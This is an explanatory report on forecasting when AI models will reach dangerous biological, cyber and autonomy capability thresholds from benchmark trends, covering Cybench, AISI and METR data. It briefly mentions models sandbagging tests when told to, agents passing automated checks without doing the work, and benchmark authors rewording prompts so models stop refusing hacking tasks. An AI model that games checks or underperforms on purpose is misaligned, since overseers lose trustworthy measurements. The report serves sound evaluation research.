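# Extrapolating Dangerous Capability Benchmark Trends Across AI Model Generations

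## What is being forecast and how dangerous capabilities are scored

Forecasting dangerous capabilities means using the test scores of past AI models to estimate when a future model will reach a stated level of skill at something that could enable severe harm. The skills fall into three domains: biology, where a model could help someone make or release a pathogen; cyberattack, where it could break into computer systems; and autonomous operation, where it does long technical work, including AI research, without human direction. An example forecast is that by August 2027 a model will have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

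Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Fewer organisations draw trend lines through the scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names two, the research group Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Individual forecasters build on figures from all these groups.

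The date matters because developers have promised to act once a model becomes capable enough. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post from 2025, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a threshold that year at roughly the point where a model could substantially help a novice obtain a biological weapon. Developers need time to build safeguards, and everyone else needs time to build their own defences, so both want advance warning.

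### Three families of test

Evaluators score each new model on a benchmark (or task suite), a fixed set of test tasks. The most common score is the pass rate, which is the share of tasks the model completes or of attempts that succeed. The criteria for success differ considerably between biology, hacking and autonomous work.

Biology tests mostly consist of expert-level questions about laboratory work. AISI has a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Another AISI test simulates a beginner who needs help. The model might be shown a photograph of a petri dish, for example, and have to help identify the colonies growing on it. Free-form answers are hard to mark against an answer key, so AISI uses other language models to grade answers to its written troubleshooting questions. It is still working on how to check these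 graders.

AISI also puts its questions to people with doctorates and reports the models' scores relative to theirs. The experts scored 38% on the biology set. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61% (0.38 × 1.6). Reading the 60% as percentage points would give 98% and wrongly suggest that models were close to the maximum score. LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses a simpler format. Its 2,457 questions, on topics such as laboratory protocols, scientific figures and biological sequences, are all multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark but lets a model score well above zero by guessing.

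Scoring is less open to dispute in hacking exercises. The organisers hide a flag, a secret string of text, inside a target system, and a player proves success by producing it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) assembles 40 such exercises from four professional-level competitions. In one, the target is a website whose login page asks for a one-time code. The model gets a copy of the site's files with a dummy flag in it, looks for weaknesses in the code, and then has to exploit them on the running site, which holds the real flag. It scores 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else. The suite also includes a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI performance: the time the first human team took to solve each exercise, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

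Because an all-or-nothing score hides partial progress, Zhang and colleagues also broke each exercise into smaller questions, such as which file contains the fault. In one run on the login exercise, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the one asking for the flag. That run scores 0.8 on one of the paper's metrics and 1 on another, so a Cybench score is hard to interpret without knowing which metric was used.

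To attempt these tasks, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act in many steps, such as typing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. It also has a token budget, a limit on how much text it can read and write during a task, measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Both the scaffold and the budget affect the score. AISI raised one model's result on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by spending two weeks improving the scaffold, and the best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

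Autonomy tests give an agent (a model in its scaffold) a long software engineering or AI research task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals another bug. A program checks the result. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model, and staff then review suspicious runs for cases where the agent passed the check without doing the work. For most tasks, METR has also paid skilled professionals to do the same work and timed them.

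Those timings are also used to calculate a second kind of score. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has an estimated 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% chance. METR estimated that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can complete, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

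### From a score to a date

To get from these tests to a warning, forecasters put the scores into a comparable series, fit a curve, project a future score, estimate when it will cross a threshold, and infer real danger from that crossing. Each step requires a new assumption. AISI's hacking tests are a good example because AISI has been open about where it had to make a choice.

A score reflects a model's skill only if the evaluators elicited its best performance and the model had not seen the questions in training, and neither is a safe assumption. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that leaked questions can inflate results, and cite work in which reasoning models' performance fell by as much as 65% when the experimenters reworded the questions. A model could also underperform on purpose. AISI had seen models do this when told to,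 but by late 2025 it had not caught any doing so unprompted during a test.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task so that scores are comparable across generations. This fixed budget probably isn't an equally fair test of every generation, because AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. The cap therefore understates the capabilities of the newest models most.

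Forecasters must also decide which models to include and what shape of curve to fit. They usually include only frontier models, those that scored higher than every model released before them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses that definition in one place but elsewhere compares a model only with its own developer's earlier releases, a looser rule that admits more data points. AISI fits an exponential curve to its time horizons and calls it "an imperfect model". TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks*, a public tracker of dangerous capabilities, also uses exponentials for measures with no upper limit but uses S-curves for percentages.

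Scores follow an S-curve because a percentage has a ceiling. This is the highest score a suite allows in practice, and faulty tasks can keep it below 100%. A suite is saturated once the leading models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, which would both likely ace an old common-sense test called WinoGrande, so the test couldn't show which is better.

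Projecting the curve forward assumes that whatever drove past progress will go on at the same pace. The *Rosetta Stone* paper concedes that its own extrapolation takes no account of those drivers: something might slow them, or AI systems might speed up AI research. Some arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches eight hours (480 minutes) is

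*d* × log₂(480 / 16) ≈ 4.9 × *d* months.

In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time *d* at 8 months, which gives 39 months, or around the end of 2028. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, which gives 23 months, or August 2027. Both calculations start from a single model, whereas a proper forecast would start from the fitted line, but the gap of well over a year between the two dates comes entirely from the change in *d*. Both dates later looked far too late. Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in AISI's tests that model solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, under the same token cap.

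A projected score gives a date for crossing a danger threshold only after someone decides which score corresponds to that threshold. Developers write their thresholds in words, such as "substantially assist", which don't specify a pass rate. *AI and Biological Risk* estimates when models could help experts develop new biological weapons. It found little direct evidence, so it relies on METR's time horizons for software tasks. If the horizon doubles about every four months from GPT-5's level, models would reach eight hours at 50% reliability around April 2026 and at 80% around December 2026, so the post settled on late 2026. It also describes time horizons as very weak proxies for biological risk. The arithmetic is correct, but the date depends almost entirely on the choice of eight hours as the threshold and of software tasks as a proxy for biology.

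The data would make this difficult even if everyone agreed on the thresholds. AISI had trouble with the data for its own trend, and METR (2026) did too when it re-scored old models on a new task suite.

| Difficulty | Instance | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A pass rate lies between 0 and 100% | Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time | The suite cannot show how much better the next model is |
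| Only a handful of frontier models appear in a year | Leaving out any one model puts AISI's 4.7-month doubling time anywhere from 4.1 to 5.0 months | A few releases fix the slope |
| Test conditions change | On METR's new suite GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell 35% and 57% | The trend steepens although no model has changed |

### From a date to real danger

Even if a forecast correctly predicts when a model will cross a capability threshold, benchmark trends can't establish whether the model can do serious harm, because the scores are not observations of harm. AISI gives a similar caution about its hacking results. Its most realistic exercises simulate attacks on small company networks, but there are no active defenders and the model starts with access to the network. AISI also cautions about its self-replication tests, which include tasks such as buying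 computing time from a cloud provider. The best models' scores on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025, but the tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do outside the laboratory, in sequence and without being noticed.

There is direct evidence that scores overstate usefulness in messier settings. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance continued to improve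 exponentially on tasks that a program can check.

AISI also runs trials with people, and the results suggest that benchmark gains reflect real capability. In one trial, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in probability is smaller than that ratio implies, but still large. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three would have succeeded with a model. AISI also reports that novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard tasks in a real laboratory. However, writing a protocol is only one of many steps toward a weapon, and this kind of trial measures help with that step alone.

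Such trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time newer models are out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes to estimate the human result from benchmarks, with a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the uplift (how much a model adds to what people can do in a harmful task), each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β says how far a change in that score shifts the uplift. Researchers would fit the β values to trials of older models, apply them to new ones, and keep fresh trials for spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift passes a set limit. This at least puts the forecast in the right units. It also brings back the assumption that the past relationship holds, now between scores and people instead of between scores and time, and a new model that helps people in a way its predecessors could not is exactly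 where the old β values would mislead. Each domain would need an equation of its own, since the benchmarks that foreshadow biological risk need not be the ones that foreshadow a jump in hacking skill.

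## Assembling scores that can be compared

A forecaster who can't test every model has to build a series from published scores, but scores published under the same test name often come from different tests. Anthropic has published three results for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the hacking suite Cybench: 82% in November 2025, 79% in February 2026 and 89% in April 2026. That ten-point spread is large compared with the 14-point gap between Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, in the February figures.

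### The record sheet

The first step is to record how each score was produced, with one row per score. Two Cybench results from 2024 and 2026 show what a row should include.

| Field | GPT-4o, from Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 12.5% | 93% |
| Model version | May 2024 release | February 2026 release |
| Task subset | All 40 | 37 of 40 |
| What counts | Flag found without hints | Flag found without hints |
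| Attempts | One per task | 30 per task, averaged to give the single-attempt rate |
| Budget | 15 steps, with limits of 6,000 tokens in and 2,000 out | Not stated with the result |
| Scaffold | Command line, with a memory of the last three steps | Code editor and several terminals at once |
| Safeguards | Prompt reworded to avoid refusals | Anthropic monitored refusals and saw no loss of performance |
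| Who ran it | The benchmark's authors | The developer |

The version matters because developers reuse names. One public leaderboard lists the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another lists the October 2024 version.

Changing the scaffold can affect a score as much as changing the model. One of Anthropic's AI research tasks asks a model to make a piece of low-level code run faster. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a best speedup of 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with about eight hours of human effort and a 300-fold speedup with about 40, so the scaffold alone moved the result from under eight hours to over 40. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released the same month, reached 222.5 times with the standard scaffold. In a trend series, that result would be a gain if the Opus 4.6 entry were 190 and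 a large drop if it were 427.

Budgets and the number of attempts often change together. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with one trial and a $2 spending cap per vulnerability, and 66.7% with 30 trials and no cap. Opus 4.6 later scored 67% with one trial. A chart comparing 66.7% with 67% would show almost no progress between the models.

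The safeguards field records whether refusals or filters could have lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues met refusals in early experiments, so they told the model that it was a security expert taking part in a challenge. After that, only two Claude models refused. Filters outside the model are harder to bypass with a prompt. Anthropic announced with Opus 4.6 that it might block malicious traffic in real time. If it does, outsiders who test through the ordinary service will be scoring the model and the filter together.

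Who ran the test also matters, because a developer can usually switch off its own filters, while an outsider has less reason to make the result look good. For ExploitBench, a newer hacking suite, Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's creators to check.

### Cybench and its conflicting scores

Cybench is a good case to practise on because many people have reported scores for it. Its 40 tasks cover six kinds of work, including cryptography, web security and forensics, and each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. In the original experiment, eight models scored between 5% and 17.5%. Scores for later Claude models appear on the benchmark's public leaderboard and in Anthropic's publications.

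| Model | Public leaderboard, 40 tasks | Anthropic, one attempt | Anthropic, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | – | 35.9% (10 attempts, 37 tasks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | – | 56% (30 attempts, 39 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 38% | – | 56% (30 attempts, 39 tasks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 60% (37 tasks) | 76.5% (10 attempts, 37 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 82% (39 tasks), 79% (37), 89% (35) | – |
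| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 90% (37 tasks), 96% (35) | 100% (30 attempts, 37 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 93% (37 tasks), 100% (35) | 100% (30 attempts, 37 tasks) |

The leaderboard figures come from a copy of Zhang and colleagues' table. That table defines its score as the success rate without subtask guidance but doesn't specify the number of attempts. If the score is based on one attempt, the gap between 55% and 60% for Sonnet 4.5 may be due entirely to the three missing tasks, since 22 solved tasks are 55% of 40 and 59.5% of 37.

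Changes in the task subset can't explain every difference between reported scores. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 reports 82% on 39 tasks, and the next card reports 79% on 37 for the same model. Even if all 37 came from the earlier 39 and Opus 4.5 had solved the two dropped tasks every time, dropping them would have lowered its average only to (0.82 × 39 − 2) / 37, or 81%.

The later rise to 89% came partly from correcting grading errors, which Anthropic says in the card for Claude Mythos Preview had marked successful submissions as wrong. On the same assumption about subsets, dropping two more tasks could have raised the average to about 84% at most, so the corrected grading probably accounts for at least half of the rise. The card's chart of results on Zhang and colleagues' tasks shows both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at 100%.

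These differences are large enough to change a forecast date. The question *When will 80% accuracy be achieved on Cybench*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covers Anthropic models of roughly Opus 4's scale. Opus 4.5's score was above 80% in November 2025, below it in the February card, and above it again in April.

Scores from outside Anthropic also disagree. Researchers at Princeton University ran Zhang and colleagues' 40 tasks for their own leaderboard. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 20% of them, twice its score in the original paper, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved none, compared with 7.5% in the paper. When scores are this low, a difference of three or four tasks can double a model's score or reduce it to zero.

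Secondary sources add errors, so each figure needs checking against the publication that first reported it. In spring 2026 TakeoverBench still listed 55% as the Cybench record, months after Anthropic had reported 82% and 93%. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) describes a climb from GPT-4o's 12.5% to Opus 4.6's 100% with 30 attempts, then Mythos Preview's 100% on the first attempt. The article mentions the change in attempts, but the two Anthropic models' scores do not differ when Anthropic gives each one attempt and uses the corrected grader.

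Even the primary publication can be wrong. Irregular, a security company that tested Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic, reports in *From Scripts to Strategy* that the model solved 31 of 48 challenges, or 65%. The categories in Anthropic's system card also add up to 31 solved, but out of 58, or 53%. The charts in Anthropic's next system card use smaller totals for four of the five categories (13, 18, 7 and 6). Adding the four network challenges, which make up the fifth category, gives 48, so Irregular's total is probably right.

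### What extra attempts do to a score

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has probability *p* = 0.3 of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. System cards call this score pass@10, and the average success rate on a single attempt pass@1. The formula can't convert a suite's pass@1 into its pass@10, or the reverse, because a suite's average is not the *p* of any particular task.

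A model can average 30% with one attempt on each of three suites and still score very differently on them with ten. In the first suite, the model has a 30% chance on every task, so ten attempts give 97%. In the second, it has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, so ten attempts give almost exactly 50%. In the third, it always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others, so ten attempts still give 30%. The formula's curve flattens as *p* rises, so spreading the same average unevenly over tasks lowers the ten-attempt score.

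Tasks in real suites vary widely in difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' task-by-task results, average credit across eight models ranges from zero on one reverse-engineering task to 69% on another. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 60% with a single attempt, and Anthropic measured 76.5% after ten attempts. If all tasks were equally difficult for the model, ten attempts would have raised the score to 99.99%. In a crude model that fits both measured figures, Sonnet 4.5 cannot solve 23.5% of the tasks and has a 78% chance per attempt of solving each of the rest.

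Extra attempts can also change the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts, GPT-4o's score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which did not change.

An exact conversion is possible for someone who has the result of every run. If a model solved a task in *c* of 30 runs, the chance that ten of those runs, picked at random, include a success is

1 − C(30 − *c*, 10) / C(30, 10),

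where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *n*. Three successes in 30 give 72%. Averaging this over tasks gives the suite's pass@10. A published average hides the *c* for each task, so a forecaster who has only the average should keep scores with different numbers of attempts in separate series.

### Repairs and their costs

The cleanest fix is to rerun all the old models in one setup, as AISI does with its fixed token budget. This is sometimes inexpensive. Running each of the Princeton leaderboard's nine models once costs about $440 in total, so 30 runs would cost around $13,000. But Anthropic puts the cost of 30 tries at one CyberGym task at about $45, which comes to roughly $68,000 per model over all 1,507 tasks. Developers also withdraw old models, and then nobody outside can rerun them.

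Rerunning does not solve the problem that newer models may have seen the tasks in training. All of Cybench's tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and the organisers published detailed solutions. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks so that the models of 2024 would mostly not have seen them in training, but models trained later lack that protection. As a warning, they cite a similar suite on which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which were held after its training data ended.

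An easier fix is to score every model only on the tasks that all the reports share. This requires results for individual tasks and leaves a smaller, noisier suite. Without those results, a forecaster can still calculate bounds. Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, so its score on the full 40 lies between 87.5% and 100%. These bounds are too wide to distinguish the best models from each other, but they are narrow compared with the rise from 17.5% in 2024.

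The setup can also enter the fit as an extra variable. In the simplest version the score of model *m* in setup *s* is

*y*ₘₛ = *a*ₘ + *b*ₛ + error,

where *a* is the model's skill and *b* is what the setup adds or takes away. Some models must appear in more than one setup, since otherwise the fit can't separate a better model from a more generous test. The equation also assumes that a setup helps every model equally, and the Cybench evidence is against this. A scaffold with a fuller terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 20% and cut GPT-4o from 17.5% to 10%, each with three attempts. Between Anthropic's February and April figures, the new subset and grading added ten points to Opus 4.5, seven to Opus 4.6 and six to Sonnet 4.6.

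The last resort is to drop the point. This avoids guessing at a correction, but a series of seven points can't lose many. Dropping badly documented scores may also remove more of one developer's models than another's. For Cybench, the best compromise is probably two short series, one from the leaderboard and one from Anthropic's single-attempt scores, with Sonnet 4.5 in both as a check.

### Missing results

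Some scores are missing because nobody ran the test. The Claude 4 card includes attacks on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, but Anthropic tested only Opus 4 on them, not Sonnet 4. The Opus 4.5 card no longer lists these networks among its tests. Anthropic also skipped pre-release testing by government institutes for Sonnet 4.6 because it said the model was not a frontier model, although Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% on Cybench, higher than any earlier Claude model except Opus 4.6.

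Other gaps appear when developers retire a suite, and these are predictable. Anthropic announced in the Opus 4.6 card that it would discontinue one of its AI research suites because the model had passed most of the thresholds, though it ran the suite again for Sonnet 4.6 that month. After Mythos Preview, it was considering whether to stop reporting capture-the-flag suites such as Cybench. The missing scores would mostly have been high. A forecaster who averages over the suites still in use will therefore see progress appear to slow, because the solved suites drop out of the average and leave the hard new ones.

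By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was highlighting ExploitBench and three other tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Putting such a suite on the same scale as Cybench requires models that score in the middle on both, and there are hardly any. On ExploitBench, every model could trigger the vulnerabilities, but only those from Opus 4.6 onward made any progress toward breaking out of the part of the browser meant to confine attacks. Cybench scores also reach 100% with Opus 4.6. Statistical methods for linking suites can't make up for this lack of overlap.

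Small changes within a suite are easier to miss. The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards both describe four network challenges, but the Opus 4.5 chart shows results out of six and the Opus 4.6 chart shows them out of five. The Mythos Preview card compares the new model, run ten times on each Cybench task, with older models run 30 times. That difference hardly affects a single-attempt average, but it would distort a comparison of how many tasks each model solved at least once.

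Biology results are often reported only as above or below a threshold. *AI and Biological Risk* says that outside testers' findings on GPT-5 come with too little context to interpret. It also cites a problem Epoch AI noticed in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4. The danger threshold was a fivefold improvement over a control group that scored 25%, which would be 125%, so the threshold makes no sense as an ordinary percentage. A result of "below threshold" on such a scale can't go into a series of pass rates.

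Where the threshold is on a usable scale, "below 50%" is still information. Entering it as 50% makes the model look too good, and leaving it out removes mostly weak models. The better method is to ask how probable the report would be under each candidate trend. If scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation σ, the probability of a result below the threshold *T* is

Φ((*T* − μ) / σ),

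where μ is the trend's prediction for that model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ as ten points. A trend that predicts 40% gives the report "below 50%" a probability of 84%, and one that predicts 60% gives it 16%. The fit multiplies these probabilities with the ones for exact scores and so favours the first trend without inventing a number for the missing result.

### Selecting the record-setters

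Once the scores are in order, most forecasters keep only the frontier models, those that set a record when they came out. On the leaderboard copy, seven of 16 models qualify, counting the first. This is reasonable for forecasting what the best available model can do, but it makes the series depend on small differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet misses the frontier because o3-mini had solved one more task a month earlier. In September 2024, o1-preview set a record on the Princeton leaderboard, but in the original paper it scored below two older models.

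Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose three equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and attempt each task once. The standard deviation of each model's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points, and the highest of the three scores will average about 57%. With ten such models, the highest will average about 62%. This is close to a worst case. If the models always solve 15 of the tasks, never solve another 15, and have a 50% chance on the other ten, the standard deviation falls to 4 points and the highest of three scores averages about 53%.

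The bias distorts the slope mainly when it changes over time, and it changes with testing practice. When more models take the test each year, the record rises even if none of them is better, so the trend looks too steep. More careful testing has the opposite effect. Averaging 30 runs cuts the first example's excess from about seven points to just over one, so a series that starts with single runs from 2024 and ends with Anthropic's 30-run averages starts too high and understates progress. If a better model scores below an earlier lucky record, its improvement is also hidden, and steady progress looks like a plateau followed by a jump.

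TakeoverBench is especially exposed to this because it fits its curves only to record scores and starts the projection from the latest one. Any luck in that score therefore affects the forecast directly. It is safer to identify the record-setting models from one set of runs and plot their scores from a new set, since good luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Where reruns are impossible, a forecaster can choose models by a rule that ignores the score, such as each developer's most expensive model at the time, and check whether the slope changes.

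## Choosing the horizontal axis: release date, training compute or spending

Once the scores are comparable, most forecasters plot them against each model's release date. The main alternatives are training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, and the money or tokens spent running the finished model on each task.

### Release date

Release dates are public and exact. Epoch AI lists the release dates of record-setting models and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number with no upper limit. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a gain of 11.5 points in 323 days, or 13 points a year. Anyone can extrapolate this trend without knowing how OpenAI made either model.

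Release date works as an axis because it captures everything that improves models: larger training runs, better algorithms, better data, and more post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant). Overall progress can stay steady even when the mix of these changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the ability of 179 models without using their release dates, and the frontier still rises in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 of the paper's units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

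Release dates depend on when companies choose to publish. If every developer held its models back for the same number of months, the slope would be right, and the forecast would give the date of release instead of the date when the capability first existed. A changing delay is worse because it distorts the slope. Suppose the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five over a year. Twelve months of progress then take up fifteen months on the chart, and the slope comes out 20% too low.

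Plotting capability against release date also doesn't show what caused a change in pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a recent acceleration to reasoning models, but companies adopted new methods at different times. In a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the ECI frontier began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models did. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. The frontier line combines both companies' results, so it can't show whether another company is about to speed up in the same way.

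### Training compute

Training compute has a plausible causal link to benchmark scores. With a fixed training recipe, a larger run lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text, and a lower loss usually goes with better scores. A forecaster who plots scores against compute can therefore estimate how they might change if chips became scarce or a developer tripled its budget, which isn't possible using release dates alone.

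Most developers of frontier models don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three misplaces a model by ln 3 / ln 4 = 0.79 years, or more than nine months.

Even exact figures need adjusting, because developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient. Such an overtrained model costs less to run but is worse than the best model the same compute could have produced. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, therefore used "scaled" compute, the smallest amount of compute that would give the same loss. The conversion relies on a scaling law, a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

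*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows. Published fits put both exponents somewhere near one third, and setting them to exactly one third keeps the arithmetic short. Call the second term *x* and the third *y*. Then *N* = (*A*/*x*)³ and *D* = (*B*/*y*)³. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

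*C* ≈ 6*ND* = 6(*AB*)³ / (*xy*)³.

For a given loss, *x* + *y* is fixed, and compute is lowest when *xy* is highest, which happens at *x* = *y*. Take an overtrained model with *x* = 0.18 and *y* = 0.06. The most efficient model with the same loss has 0.12 for both terms, with 3.4 times the parameters and one eighth of the data. It needs (0.18 × 0.06 / 0.12²)³ = 0.75³, or 42%, of the compute. If the overtrained model used 10²⁴ FLOP, its scaled compute is 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

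This correction requires *N* and *D*, which closed developers usually keep as secret as the compute. It also omits later improvements in algorithms, which make the whole curve outdated.

Suppose a curve fitted to today's models puts a capability threshold at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest training run so far used 10²⁶. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year, it will reach the threshold in ln 6 / ln 4 = 1.29 years, or 15.5 months. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for any given capability level sixfold a year, the gap closes by a factor of 24 a year, and the wait is ln 6 / ln 24 = 0.56 years, or 6.8 months. A forecast that keeps the curve fixed is almost nine months too late. If the curve had been fitted to year-old data, the requirement would by now have fallen to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest existing run would be enough.

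The sixfold rate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

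| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait in the example |
|---|---|
| None (fixed curve) | 15.5 months |
| 1.9-fold | 10.6 months |
| Threefold | 8.7 months |
| Sixfold | 6.8 months |

Patel and Han's rate is probably too low for frontier models, because many new algorithms help more in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If algorithms behave this way, no single yearly rate is right at every scale. The rate is also hard to estimate from frontier models, because training compute has risen with release date and the same gain can be attributed to either.

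### Does a compute curve stay put?

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gathered about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones on six general benchmarks. Models built on the same base can score very differently after post-training, so they fitted an upper boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute don't exceed. The boundary is an S-curve:

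*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *H* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz*)),

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, *y*₀ is the floor, *y*₀ + *H* is the ceiling, and *a* and *b* set the curve's position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted boundary is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They then split the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary in one period and checked it in the next. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would again have scored at or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, more than the expected 2% of new models scored above the boundary, so models were reaching higher scores than before with the same compute. Instruction following showed a similar but smaller shift.

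A two-point error can double the share of new models that beat the boundary, from the intended 2% to 4%, and the measure doesn't account for how far above it they score. Averaged over all the tests, the S-curve missed its target by 2.2 points, while a flat line that didn't use compute missed by 3.6.

The test also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared. It therefore supports reusing a curve a few months later, but provides no evidence about larger training runs, which a forecast of the next frontier model usually needs. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. On knowledge-heavy tests, models were close to the boundary before post-training, while in mathematics they were far below it. Hacking and autonomous work probably resemble mathematics here, so a fixed compute curve would tend to predict that these capabilities will arrive later than they do.

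### Pretraining loss as a substitute for compute

A developer that won't reveal its compute might still reveal what the compute achieved. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes log-perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss, which is minus the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower values are better.

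The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two straight segments to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the fit, and METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

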